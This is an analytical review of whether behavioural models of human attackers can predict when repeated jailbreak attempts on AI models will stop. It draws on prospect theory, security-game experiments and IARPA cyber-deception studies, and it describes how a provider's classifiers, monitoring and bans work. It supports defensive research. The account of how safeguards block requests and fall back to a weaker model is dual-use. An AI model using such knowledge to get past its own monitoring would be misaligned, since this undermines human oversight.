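# Can behavioural models of human attackers predict when jailbreak attempts on AI models will stop?

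## Repeated jailbreak attempts as a choice to continue or stop

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as writing ransomware. People who want to misuse a model often have to try many times, and most eventually give up. If a model refuses ten versions of the same request from one account in one evening, staff at the company that runs it can investigate the account, send a warning, close the account or leave it alone. The right choice depends partly on whether the user will try again.

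Psychologists and economists have built models of how people take risks, including the mistakes they regularly make. Some security researchers have used these models to predict what human attackers will do. It is less clear whether the models can also predict when a jailbreaker will stop.

### The safeguards an attacker meets in 2026

This section uses Anthropic's Fable models as its example because the company has described its safeguards in some detail. It lists model safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. The newest version, Fable 5.2, came out in November with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The description below covers how the safeguards work in Fable 5, from June, and Fable 5.1, from September.

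Safety training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, so an attacker often meets an ordinary refusal first. Classifiers are separate AI systems that monitor the conversation and can cut it off. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the classifiers for cyberattacks work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines that traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, a blocked request then goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that users are also notified of the block. The attacker therefore learns at once that the attempt has failed, but may still get an answer from the weaker model.

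Access controls limit who can use which version. Anthropic offers the same underlying model with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos, only to organisations it has vetted. In offline monitoring, the company searches stored data for patterns of misuse after the conversation. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, and defended this policy in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

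Monitoring can lead to a warning, a suspension or the loss of the account. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received 52,000 appeals in the same period and reversed 1,700 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where the company offers no service, so they can't be used to count jailbreakers.

An account with ten refusals may not belong to an attacker. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes on harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A security consultant testing a client's network may therefore be blocked ten times and still have good reason to keep rewording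 the request.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its stated aim is to make jailbreaks either narrow, so that each unlocks very little, or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. Its draft scale for grading jailbreaks reflects this aim by scoring a technique low for ease of use if it needs skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works on the first or second try. Making jailbreaks expensive protects a model only if attackers stop before they succeed, so this defence depends on an assumption about when they will quit, even if nobody has written it down.

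### The decision after each failure

An attempt is one try at a jailbreak, and it ends in success, a refusal, a block or a sanction. After every failure that leaves the account open, the attacker can try again or stop. The reason to continue is the prize, which may be working malware, money or the satisfaction of beating the system. The attacker has to guess the chance of success, since nobody publishes it. The reasons to stop are the effort and expense of another try and the risk of a sanction.

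Most conversational attempts mainly require time. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2 (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a thousand-token message and a reply of the same length cost about five cents. Thinking up a new approach may take twenty minutes. Long tasks in which the model works as an agent cost more, but a person working by hand will usually lose patience before running out of money.

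A stopping rule is the condition under which an attacker stops trying. An attacker might stop after ten failures, at midnight, or when success looks hopeless, and may never have put the rule into words. A provider cannot see the rule and can at best estimate the quitting rate, the share of attackers still trying who give up after the next failure. If 1,000 attackers have each failed ten times and 300 of them never try again, the quitting rate after the tenth failure is 30%. For an account with ten failures, a provider with no other information would estimate a 70% chance of an eleventh attempt.

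The stopping rate is hard to measure. A ban ends the sequence without any decision by the attacker, and someone who moves to a new account looks the same as someone who has given up. The rate also combines people who differ in persistence, so if it falls from 30% after the tenth failure to 10% after the fiftieth, each person may have become less likely to stop, or the casual attackers may have left.

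### Expected utility

The standard economic account of such a choice is expected utility theory. It assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much the person wants it, multiplies that by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The person picks the option with the highest total. For an attacker who counts outcomes at their money value and looks only one attempt ahead, the rule is to try again if

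pV > c + qL

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V the value of the prize, c the cost of the attempt, q the chance of a sanction and L the harm it would do. An attacker who sees a 2% chance at something worth $240, with no risk of a ban, should pay up to $4.80 for the attempt.

The formula leaves out earlier attempts because the hours spent on them are gone whether or not the attacker continues. If p, V, c, q and L all stay the same, the eleventh attempt is therefore worth as much as the first, and an attacker who had good reason to start has good reason to continue indefinitely. An expected-utility attacker stops because one of these values has changed. For example, ten refusals may have lowered the estimate of p, or c may have risen because it is late at night. The calculation is more complicated if the attacker looks beyond the next attempt, because a failure can teach them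 something useful for later ones, but past effort still plays no part.

People do not reliably choose this way. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, criticised expected utility as a description of behaviour and proposed an alternative, which they later revised. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), which presents the revised version, reports a test in which 156 money managers chose between bets on the next day's stock market. Two of the problems were identical except that, if the market did poorly, both bets paid $25,000 in the first problem and nothing in the second. Under expected utility, a change common to both bets should not alter which one a person prefers, but 53% of the managers switched from the safer bet to the riskier one.

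### Prospect theory

Prospect theory changes how expected-utility theory treats both outcomes and probabilities. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, the outcome they treat as neither, rather than by where it leaves them overall. They also distort the probabilities.

The value function covers the outcomes. With the median estimates of Tversky and Kahneman it is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

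v(x) = −λ(−x)^0.88 for losses, with λ = 2.25

The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra dollar gained or lost count slightly less than the one before. The loss-aversion parameter, λ, makes a loss weigh 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. In one test, people wanted a possible win of about $202 before they would accept an even chance of losing $100.

The weighting function covers the probabilities:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

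Here γ is 0.61 for gains, and a similar parameter of 0.69 takes its place for losses. For a 2% chance of a gain, 0.02^0.61 is about 0.092 and 0.98^0.61 about 0.988. Their sum, 1.080, raised to the power 1/0.61 gives about 1.134, and 0.092 divided by 1.134 is 0.081. A 2% chance of winning therefore counts as if it were about 8%. Large probabilities shrink instead, so that an even chance of a gain counts as about 42%. (The 1992 version applies these weights to the chance of doing at least this well, rather than to each outcome separately. With a single prize the two come to the same thing.)

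These numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure sums. The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times its average payoff of $2. Of the 25 students, 22 took risks for unlikely gains, played safe with likely gains, and did the reverse for losses. The students' pay did not depend on their choices, though Tversky and Kahneman cite other work in which real stakes made little difference.

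For a jailbreaker, overweighting a small chance of success can encourage another attempt while loss aversion discourages it. If an attempt at the same $240 prize has a 2% chance of success and costs $5 of the attacker's time, the expected return is $4.80, which is less than the cost. Under prospect theory, however, the possible net gain of $235 has a weighted value of about 9.9, slightly more than enough to offset about −8.5 for the likely loss of $5, so the attacker tries again. A sanction would make another attempt less attractive, because people also overweight small chances of loss. A 5% risk of a ban, for example, is weighted as about 11%.

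The theory is weakest for very small chances and unknown odds, and jailbreakers can face both. Tversky and Kahneman vouch for the weighting formula only between 5% and 95%, and warn that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. The 2% chance in the worked example is outside that range. If a jailbreaker's real chance is one in a thousand per attempt, the theory allows for either obsessive persistence or quitting immediately. The experiment also told people the odds, whereas a jailbreaker has to guess them. People often prefer a bet in a field they know well to a matched bet on pure chance, even when they cannot put an exact probability on it. This preference might keep skilled attackers going longer than novices, but that is a guess from a general finding.

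The reference point is a bigger problem, because prospect theory as first stated had no formal account of how people frame a choice. An attacker who counts from the start of the evening sees three wasted hours as a loss to win back, while one who starts counting again with each attempt sees no loss. The theory as stated also evaluates one gamble at a time, and its predictions can become extreme over a series of gambles. In the model in Ebert and Strack's *Until the Bitter End*, a person who does not foresee abandoning their own plans may never stop gambling.

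It is also hard to predict what any single account will do. When Tversky and Kahneman gave the same students the same gambles on different days, the correlation between the two sets of valuations averaged only 0.55, out of a maximum of 1. They concluded that individual choices are too noisy to analyse without pooling many of them. A provider might therefore forecast accurately how many of a thousand accounts will try again but still predict poorly whether a particular account will.

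### Bounded rationality

Prospect theory still assumes that the attacker weighs up a gamble, only with the wrong weights. Bounded rationality, a term Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, describes how people decide when they have limited information, time and mental capacity for working out the best choice. Simon's best-known example is a person who stops searching at the first option that is good enough, without asking whether a later one might be better. A jailbreaker of this kind might accept the weaker model's answer, or quit because no new idea comes to mind, without estimating a probability.

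Researchers disagree about how much of this a defender can use. Some think human biases are regular enough that a defender can measure them, predict what attackers will do, and even design defences to exploit them. On a simpler view, the defender only needs to consider how much time or money each attacker will put into a misuse attempt, because attackers stop once a jailbreak requires more than that, whatever the psychology behind the limit. Others would keep models of the attacker out of the defence, because the attacker who does the damage may not fit the pattern, and may be a program that doesn't get tired.

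## Security-game models of biased human attackers

The most developed attempt to exploit attackers' biases comes from physical security. Airport police have too few patrols to guard every place all the time, and which places are safest to leave unguarded depends on what an attacker would choose. Researchers have written software that uses game theory to plan patrols, and agencies have used it to protect Los Angeles International Airport and several US ports, and to assign air marshals to flights.

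The first of these systems assumed an attacker who reasons perfectly. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaced that attacker with models of human choice and tested them on people. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, added more models and a larger test. They argue that a plan built for a perfect reasoner may fail against anyone who decides differently, and that it ignores many errors in human decision-making that psychologists already know about and a defender could exploit.

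### The Stackelberg security game

In a Stackelberg security game the defender moves first, by committing to a plan that gives each target a certain probability of protection. The attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities, though not where the guards will be on a given day, and then picks one target. Let x be the probability that a guard is at the target, R the attacker's reward if no guard is there, and P the penalty, a negative number, if one is. An attack is then worth, on average,

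U = xP + (1 − x)R

Suppose one guard protects two gates. An attacker who chooses gate A wins 8 points if the guard is away and loses 2 if the guard is there. At gate B, the attacker wins 4 or loses 6. The defender loses 10 points if the attacker gets through either gate, and nothing otherwise. If the guard spends 70% of the time at A and 30% at B, attacking A earns the attacker an average of 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 8 = 1 point, and attacking B earns an average of 0.3 × (−6) + 0.7 × 4 = 1 point.

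The attacker has no reason to prefer either gate. The standard solution assumes that an attacker facing such a tie picks the target that is better for the defender, which here is gate A, where the guard usually is. This assumption is reasonable because the defender can break the tie by guarding A very slightly less. If the attacker picks A, the defender expects to lose 3 points, and no other plan does better against a perfect reasoner. Guarding A more would make the attacker switch to B, and guarding it less would make A easier to rob.

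People do not break ties in the defender's favour. If half of them choose gate B, the average loss rises from 3 points to 5. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments where players chose among eight gates protected by three guards. In one game, the guard plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker made every gate worth about 1.65 points on average to the player. The defender would have gained about 2.7 points on average if everyone had chosen gate 6, but only 23% did. Another 36% chose gate 8, the worst choice for the defender, which offered just 2 points but was guarded only 7% of the time. Over all players, the defender lost about 1.6 points on average.

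### Quantal response

Quantal response is a choice rule in which people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability that an attacker picks target i is

q_i = e^(kU_i) / Σ_j e^(kU_j)

where the sum runs over all the targets. The rationality parameter, k, sets how closely choices follow value. At k = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as k grows the attacker comes closer to always picking the best target. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. (Security researchers usually write k as λ, but it has nothing to do with the λ of loss aversion.)

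Yang and colleagues estimated k at 0.55 from 80 people who each played 35 games. With that value, the defender of the two gates can improve on the supposedly optimal plan by making the better-guarded gate, A, slightly more tempting. If the guard spends 60% of the time at A instead of 70%, gate A is worth 2 points to the attacker and gate B is worth 0. Gate A then has a weight of e^1.1, or about 3, and gate B has a weight of e^0 = 1, so 75% of attackers choose A. The average loss is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 4.5 points, compared with 5 under the original plan, where the tie splits the attackers evenly.

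### The prospect-theory attacker

The second model of Yang and colleagues gives the attacker the value and weighting functions of prospect theory. The attacker works out for each target

π(x)V(P) + π(1 − x)V(R)

where V is the value function and π the weighting function, and takes the target with the highest total. The reference point is zero. One version uses standard parameters from the psychological literature, with 0.64 as the weighting parameter for gains and losses alike. Another uses parameters fitted to the players' own choices. These put loss aversion at 2.2, close to the standard 2.25, but made the value of losses flatten out much faster as they grew. Both versions also come in a more cautious form, in which the attacker may pick any target that is nearly as good as the best.

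Under the original 70% plan, the standard parameters give gate A a value of about −0.3 and gate B about −1.6, so this attacker always picks A. Both values are negative, even though each gate is worth one point on average, because the possible penalties weigh more than the rewards. An attacker who could walk away, gaining and losing nothing, would prefer to do so, but the model cannot represent that choice because it only compares the gates with each other.

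### Tests against human players

For the main 2013 experiment, Yang and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They drew up seven sets of payoffs and ten defence plans for each, which made 70 games. Each person played 40 of them, and at least 80 people played each game. The screen showed each gate's reward, penalty and chance of meeting a guard. Players received 50 cents plus one cent per point, and earned an average bonus of $1.45.

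Three of the ten plans used quantal response, one of them with extra weight on the least-guarded gate, and four used prospect theory. Of the other three, one was designed for a perfectly rational attacker and one for an attacker who always strikes where the defender would lose most. The third was COBRA, the strongest earlier plan, which allows for errors and for people's tendency to see probabilities as more equal than they are.

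The quantal-response plans did best. All three beat the perfect-reasoner plan by a statistically significant margin in six of the seven sets of payoffs, and beat COBRA by such a margin in five. They beat the basic prospect-theory plan with standard parameters in all seven. The smaller 2011 study also found that the new methods outperformed the previous leader. In a further test with 80 people, extra weight on the least-guarded gate helped when the defender would lose a lot from an attack there. More than 10% of players attacked that gate when the ordinary quantal-response plans left it lightly guarded.

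None of the models was good at predicting a single choice. Players picked the gate that quantal response rated most likely only 33% of the time. The figure was the same for the perfect reasoner, because both models rate the gate with the highest average value most likely, and it was below 30% for prospect theory. Quantal response was much better at predicting what share of players would choose each gate. The distance between predicted and actual shares, where zero is perfect, was about 0.22 for quantal response, 0.76 for the perfect reasoner and 0.81 for prospect theory.

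This comparison puts prospect theory at a disadvantage because its attacker always chooses the top-rated gate. The model therefore predicts that everyone will attack the same gate, and it is wrong about everyone who chooses another. The experiment didn't test a model that combined prospect theory's values with quantal response's randomness, so the result may show only that a model of human choice needs some randomness.

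The experiment provides no evidence about stopping, because every player had to open one of the eight gates in every game. Players also did not learn whether they had won or lost until the end of the session, so they could not react to a failure even by changing gates.

### Weighted features and repeated attacks

Quantal response still assumes that attackers calculate expected values, only imprecisely. Subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR, drops that assumption. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, describe it in a survey of the field. The attacker scores each target by adding up its visible features:

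U_i = w₁x_i + w₂R_i + w₃P_i

The scores then go into the quantal response formula, with k set to 1 because the size of the weights already determines how strongly differences in score affect the attacker's choice. Researchers fit the weights by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. They can also add other features, such as the distance to the target.

*Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (Abbasi, Short and colleagues, 2015) applied this approach to thieves who strike repeatedly and change their plans as they go. In the experiment, 167 players travelled around a small metro network collecting stars from six stations while two officers patrolled. In the simplest SUQR model, ten extra percentage points of police coverage put players off about as much as losing 1.2 stars, and one extra unit of travel put them off about as much as losing 1.8.

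The paper sets out ten models. SUQR predicted players' movements better than quantal response, though for its simplest form the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). Adding prospect theory's functions to SUQR gave the best results, which partly answers the question about noise left open by the earlier experiment. The error of this best model was still only about 17% smaller than the perfect reasoner's.

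The fitted functions also reversed prospect theory's pattern. Players underweighted chances of meeting an officer below about 13% and overweighted higher ones. A 5% risk counts as about 3% with the fitted parameters and 11% with the standard ones, so the fitted parameters imply that a small risk of a ban deters people less than it should, while the standard ones imply that it deters them more. The players also appeared to care more about gains than losses, but that finding is weaker because officers took nothing from them and a "loss" meant moving to a station with fewer stars.

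Abbasi and colleagues ended the game at random, with a 10% chance after each station visit, to reflect that a metro thief eventually goes home. The experimenters set this probability and players could not influence it. It stayed the same whether the last visit had brought ten stars or none.

Kar and colleagues compared models in a repeated game about poaching and proposed one called SHARP, which takes into account the attacker's earlier successes and failures. De Nittis and Trovò report from this work that attackers tended to choose targets similar to those where they had succeeded in the previous round and to avoid targets similar to those where they had failed. SHARP is based on these two patterns. For each type of target, it subtracts failures from successes in each round, divides by the total number of attacks, and averages the results over the rounds. Three successes and seven failures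 in a round give −0.4. If the average is negative, the modelled attacker gives less weight to the animals at that type of target and more to the patrols. The fitted probability weights had the same unexpected shape as in the metro game.

SHARP is the closest of these models to the jailbreaker's situation, since failure changes what the attacker does next. But failure can only make the attacker switch targets (displacement), not give up, because the attack probabilities add up to 100% in every round. A poacher who has failed everywhere is therefore as certain to attack again as one who has never failed.

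Later researchers have tried to learn the attacker's bias without assuming its form. In *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) trained a neural network on 5,000 past plays of each game to estimate how well a given defence plan would do, without giving it a description of the bias. Its estimates were less accurate for attackers following prospect theory than for those following quantal response, with average errors of 0.23 and 0.10 in the largest one-step games, on payoffs between −1 and 1. The attackers were simulations programmed with a known bias, and each had to choose a target, so the study shows that a network can recover a bias from data if the bias is stable.

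Some of the larger claims for this approach also come from simulations. *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* cites simulations by Veksler and Buchler in which defences that modelled the attacker's thinking stopped 10–50% more attacks than defences based on standard game theory. This research is still active, and *Beyond Best Response* (2026) applies quantal response to planning deception.

### The insider attack game

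The insider attack game in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) does let attackers back out. Players act as employees trying to steal data from their company's computers. Two security analysts each monitor one of six computers. The player sees the reward, penalty and chance of monitoring for each computer and selects one. A message may then warn that the computer is being monitored, and the player either goes ahead or withdraws for zero points. The game has 100 such trials, in four rounds of 25.

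A monitored computer always triggers a warning, and an algorithm adds enough false warnings to make the average gain from attacking after a warning exactly zero. For example, an attacker might gain 5 points from a computer if no analyst is watching and lose 5 if one is, with an analyst watching 36% of the time. The algorithm also shows the warning in another 36% of cases, so half of all warnings are true and the expected gain from ignoring one is zero. A perfectly rational attacker who settles ties in the defender's favour would withdraw at every warning, and so would attack in only 33% of trials.

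Players who received warnings attacked in 79.4% of trials. A second group, who also saw how often each computer's warnings were bluffs, attacked in 81.1%. In a third group, which never received warnings, every computer was worth attacking on average, and players attacked in 98.4% of trials. Players withdrew in about a fifth of trials in the two groups with warnings and almost never in the group without them.

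The gap between the predicted 33% and the observed 79% exaggerates how badly people chose. Players lost nothing on average by ignoring a warning, so the 33% depends entirely on the assumption that attackers heed warnings when the two choices are tied. A quantal-response attacker would ignore about half the warnings and so attack in roughly two-thirds of trials. The players attacked more often than that, and if they always attacked when they saw no warning, they must have ignored about 69% of warnings.

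Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, explain this persistence with a model of memory. Their simulated player averages the remembered results of past attacks, giving more weight to recent, frequent and similar ones, and attacks if the average is above zero. The average also includes the results it expected, so hopeful expectations can keep it attacking after a loss. The researchers describe this as a form of confirmation bias. The simulated player attacked about 49% of the time without the remembered expectations and about 79% with them, like the human players.

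They then updated the simulation with each person's actual choices and results, and used it to predict that person's next move. It was right in 86% to 91% of trials, depending on the round. This was more accurate than any of the models of gate choice, but the task was easier. The players attacked about four times out of five, so predicting "attack" every time would have been right nearly 80% of the time. In simulations, warnings tailored to the individual lowered the attack rate by an average of only 2.7%, though they also moved attacks towards the monitored computers.

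Withdrawing is closer to quitting than any option in the gate or metro games, but a player who withdrew went on to the next trial. It is more like a jailbreaker deciding not to send one risky message than giving up for the night. *Cyber Security*, an experiment on the effects of penalising defenders, uses a repeated game in which the adversary can also choose not to attack.

Some people did leave the insider attack game for good. Of the 328 who took part in the 2021 study, 25 did not finish or did not submit the code that proved they had. Cranford and colleagues excluded them from the analysis, which is normal practice in a study of how people play. Researchers studying quitting would have started with those 25, although some of them may only have forgotten the code.

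### Adding the option to quit

The quantal response formula can include quitting as one more option with a value of its own. Return to the two gates with the guard at A for 60% of the time, so that A is worth 2 points and B is worth 0, and keep k at 0.55. The result depends on what the attacker thinks quitting is worth:

| Value of quitting | Chooses gate A | Chooses gate B | Quits |
|---|---|---|---|
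| Not an option | 75% | 25% | – |
| −2 points (giving up feels like defeat) | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| 0 points | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 points (the evening has better uses) | 43% | 14% | 43% |

In every row, three people choose gate A for each one who chooses gate B, so a researcher who records only which gate people attack would see the same pattern whether 8% or 43% of them were leaving. More data of the same kind would not help. The general reason, given by De Nittis and Trovò, is that raising the value of every target by the same amount leaves all the attack probabilities unchanged. Researchers can therefore learn from choices among targets only how the targets compare with each other, while whether someone stops depends on how the targets compare with not attacking at all.

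The prospect-theory attacker has a natural value for quitting, because a person who leaves with nothing gained or lost is at the reference point. But the forecast then depends on the penalty the modeller sets for failure. With the penalties in the two-gate example under the 70% plan, the attacker quits at once. Thakoor, Jabbari and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Bounded Rationality in Risk-based Cyber Camouflage Games*, study an attacker who must guess which software a disguised computer runs. They estimate this attacker's risk aversion from data, since values measured in other settings may not carry over, and they count a failed attack as zero. If their attacker could quit, it would never do so while any attack had a chance of working. A refused jailbreak takes some time and perhaps puts the account at some risk, so its penalty falls somewhere between those in the two cases.

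For a jailbreaker deciding between one more attempt and stopping, quantal response gives a quitting rate of

1 / (1 + e^(k(U_try − U_quit)))

If nothing changes from one failure to the next, the quitting rate is constant. At 20%, about half the attackers would remain after three failures and 11% after ten. The rate can rise or fall only if failure changes the perceived value of another attempt or of stopping, and the formula has no rule for either. SHARP and the memory model of Cranford and colleagues both include a rule for how failure affects the value of attacking, but they were fitted to people who had to keep playing.

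A provider also could not reuse the published value of k, because it depends on the units of reward. In the gate games, a point was worth one cent. With k at 0.55 for each cent, an attacker would be about 245 times as likely to choose an option worth ten cents more, so the model would predict that almost any jailbreaker with a serious prize behaves like a perfect reasoner.

Quantal response predictions also depend on how the options are counted. Suppose another attempt and quitting seem equally good to the attacker. If "try again" is a single option, the predicted quitting rate is 50%. If the attacker has ten ideas for the next message and the formula treats each as a separate option, the rate falls to 1 in 11, or 9%. Having more ideas probably does keep people going, but ten rewordings of one request should count for less than ten different approaches, and basic quantal response treats them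 the same. The experimenters fixed the number of gates in the gate games, but a jailbreaker's options have no natural count, and a provider cannot see the ideas that an attacker never sends.

The security-game models may be more useful for predicting where attackers will go next than whether they will stop. A provider that has blocked someone on one of its models could treat its other models, new accounts and competitors' products as the targets, and estimate how the people who carry on will divide among them. The provider would need to know how well protected each option looks to the attacker, whereas players in these games saw each target's protection as a percentage on the screen. To predict how many people carry on, researchers would need to fit the models to attackers who were free to leave.

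## Experiments that measure and exploit hackers' biases

Most players in the security games were ordinary people choosing among a few targets with the odds on the screen. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has since paid for experiments in which skilled hackers attack realistic company networks. The experiments are part of ReSCIND (Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses), a programme based on the idea that a defender can detect an attacker's biases and use them to waste the attacker's time.

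IARPA (2024) planned a 45-month programme with five teams, starting in late 2023. The teams have built two kinds of tool. Sensors are software that uses an attacker's actions to estimate how strongly a bias affects the attacker. Triggers, or cues, are things the defender plants in the network to provoke a bias, such as a file with a tempting name. The studies in IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* range from questionnaires for over 1,200 people in 30 countries to 11-hour online hacking contests. In some, participants only said what they would do. For example, IARPA (2025) describes a study in which 111 people with a security background made an attacker's choices in a fictional campaign.

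### The GAMBiT intrusion experiments

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an experiment in which 61 skilled participants each spent two eight-hour days trying to break into a simulated small company and steal its data. Each participant attacked a private copy of the same 38-machine network, in which 13 machines formed the only complete route to the most valuable targets.

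The experiment had three rounds. In the summer of 2024, 19 people attacked a network with cues in it. A control group of 20 people attacked the network without cues, starting in November. Another 22 people faced an improved set of cues in February and March 2025, after the researchers had moved several to places where attackers were more likely to find them. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, describe the recordings, which include keystrokes, network traffic, hourly questionnaires and the participants' own notes. (They count 20 people in the last round, not 22.)

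Participants did worse when the network contained cues. The researchers ranked each person's progress from 1 to 12. Most never passed the second step, but median progress was greater in the control group than in either group with cues (p = 0.0495). In the last round, participants with cues sent about 50% of their commands to machines on the true route, compared with 68% in the control group (p = 0.003). The cues also made participants easier to detect, because they set off more intrusion alerts on one of the first machines they reached (p = 0.038).

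The progress result only just meets the usual p < 0.05 threshold, and the control group was tested in a separate round, not alongside the group that saw the cues. The researchers recruited and screened people for the last two rounds together, which should have made those groups similar. But they also upgraded their monitoring between rounds, and that upgrade, or any other change over the winter, could look like an effect of the cues.

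Even if the cues caused the difference, they may not have done so by triggering biases. The networks with cues contained false leads that the control network lacked, and false leads waste an unbiased attacker's time too. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a control network with the same number of false leads, none of which targeted a bias.

The results for individual cues were mixed. The table below covers the five cues that participants encountered most often, and combines the numbers from Beltz and colleagues with the assessment in IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiment 3*.

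| Cue | Bias it targets | People who met it | People who interacted with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes offering a risky shortcut | Loss aversion | 17 | 12 | Drew significantly more activity to the machine with the notes |
| Command that ends the attacker's session | Confirmation bias and sunk-cost bias | 14 | 8 | Significant on some measures, but no clear rise in repeat logins |
| Fake administrator accounts | Base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) | 13 | 9 | Not significant |
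| Password-protected decoy file | Sunk-cost bias | 18 | 10 | No significant difference in direct comparisons |
| Files with tempting names | Availability (relying on what comes to mind easily) | 10 | 6 | Slightly more downloads, marginally significant |

Of these cues, the command that ends the session is the most like a refusal. It disconnected attackers from the machine, so anyone who kept using it would have had to log in repeatedly. Beltz and colleagues found no clear increase in logins, but few people encountered this cue, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

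IARPA judged the loss-aversion cue the most successful. In the last round, the share of attack techniques aimed at the machine with that cue was four times as high as in the control group. IARPA also found that cues tended to affect experts less than novices, which would limit the cues' use against the most dangerous attackers.

*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025), a separate analysis of 33 participants, found that the cues did not significantly change how many attack techniques people used (p = 0.189). This is compatible with the main result, since an attacker can use just as many techniques while wasting more effort on the wrong machines.

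### The sunk-cost rule

Sunk-cost bias means continuing because of what one has already spent. It matters more for repeated jailbreak attempts than the other biases in GAMBiT because it directly concerns whether someone carries on after failing. GAMBiT's sensor uses this rule for when an attacker continues with a target:

expected reward ≥ −λ × sunk cost

Here λ is the strength of the sunk-cost bias, not of loss aversion. The expected reward is net of future costs, so it can be negative. An attacker with λ = 0 gives up once the expected reward from another attempt is negative, as expected utility theory recommends. An attacker with a larger λ will accept an expected loss, and the more they have already spent, the larger the loss they will accept.

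The sensor applies the rule in reverse. If an attacker repeats an action against a target that the model rates as no longer worth attacking, the sensor raises its estimate of the attacker's sunk-cost bias by an amount that depends on how irrational the repetition looks. But the model can only estimate what the attacker expects to gain, so an attacker who is more optimistic than that estimate will look biased.

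Under this rule, an attacker who loses little by retrying will either stop before a certain number of failures or never stop. Suppose each failed attempt loses the attacker c and does no other harm. The expected reward from one more attempt is then at worst −c, when success is impossible. After n failures the attacker has lost nc and will accept any expected reward down to −λnc. Once n reaches 1/λ, even a hopeless attempt satisfies the rule. With a λ of 0.1, this happens at the tenth failure. Since real people do stop, a usable version of the rule would need another factor that grows with failure, such as tiredness or the risk of a ban.

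There is some evidence that hackers have this bias. *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Cyber Attackers from An Empirical Study* (Aggarwal, Rubaiyet Nowmi and colleagues, 2024) found signs of it in people who kept attacking the same system despite earlier failures. In *The Cyberpsychology of Hackers*, Zak Fry of GrammaTech, a security company that led another ReSCIND team, also lists it among the biases that defenders can most easily use. Neither source gives a value for λ that a provider could use.

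### Conflicting measures of loss aversion

Loss aversion produced GAMBiT's strongest result for a single cue, but the project's own tools disagree about what a loss-averse attacker does. The sensor assumes that such an attacker prefers actions with a low risk of detection. (The published description says that high-risk and low-risk actions both raise the loss-aversion score, which is presumably a slip.)

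The cue was designed on nearly the opposite assumption. Attackers found notes from a previous intruder that mentioned a username and password. They could try these immediately, which was fast but risky, or spend longer on a more reliable way in. The cue's designers reasoned that the slow route would feel like a loss of time, so loss aversion would push people towards trying the password. An attacker who tried it immediately would therefore count as loss-averse by the designers' reasoning but as the reverse under the sensor's assumption. IARPA's data sheet gives a third interpretation, in which the biased attacker focuses on the password because they want to hold on to something they have already found.

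Prospect theory can accommodate all of these because it does not fix the reference point. If attackers compare outcomes with the access they have now, detection is a loss and they should be careful. If they compare outcomes with finishing by the end of the day, they are already behind, and people often take risks to avoid a loss. The cue's success shows that many hackers will try a password they find, but because GAMBiT did not measure the participants' reference points, it does not show that loss aversion is the reason.

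#### Evidence from hackers' notes

Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, looked for loss aversion in the notes of 17 people from a two-day ReSCIND exercise. They had a language model divide the notes into separate actions and mark each one that would help the hacker keep access to a machine. They assumed that loss-averse people work harder to keep what they have. Participants used about 14 techniques for keeping access on average, ranging from 6 to 27.

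People who described themselves as less willing to take risks used more of these techniques, about 4.4 more for each point lower on the risk questionnaire (p = 0.045). But the statistical model as a whole was not significant (p = 0.133), and the questionnaire measures general willingness to take risks, not loss aversion. Two other scales are more closely related to prospect theory because they test whether people change their minds when the same choice is described as a gain or a loss, but neither had a significant relationship with the number of techniques.

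This measure also conflicts with GAMBiT's sensor, which classes installing a way back into a machine as risky because a defender may notice it. Hans and colleagues count the same action as a sign of loss aversion.

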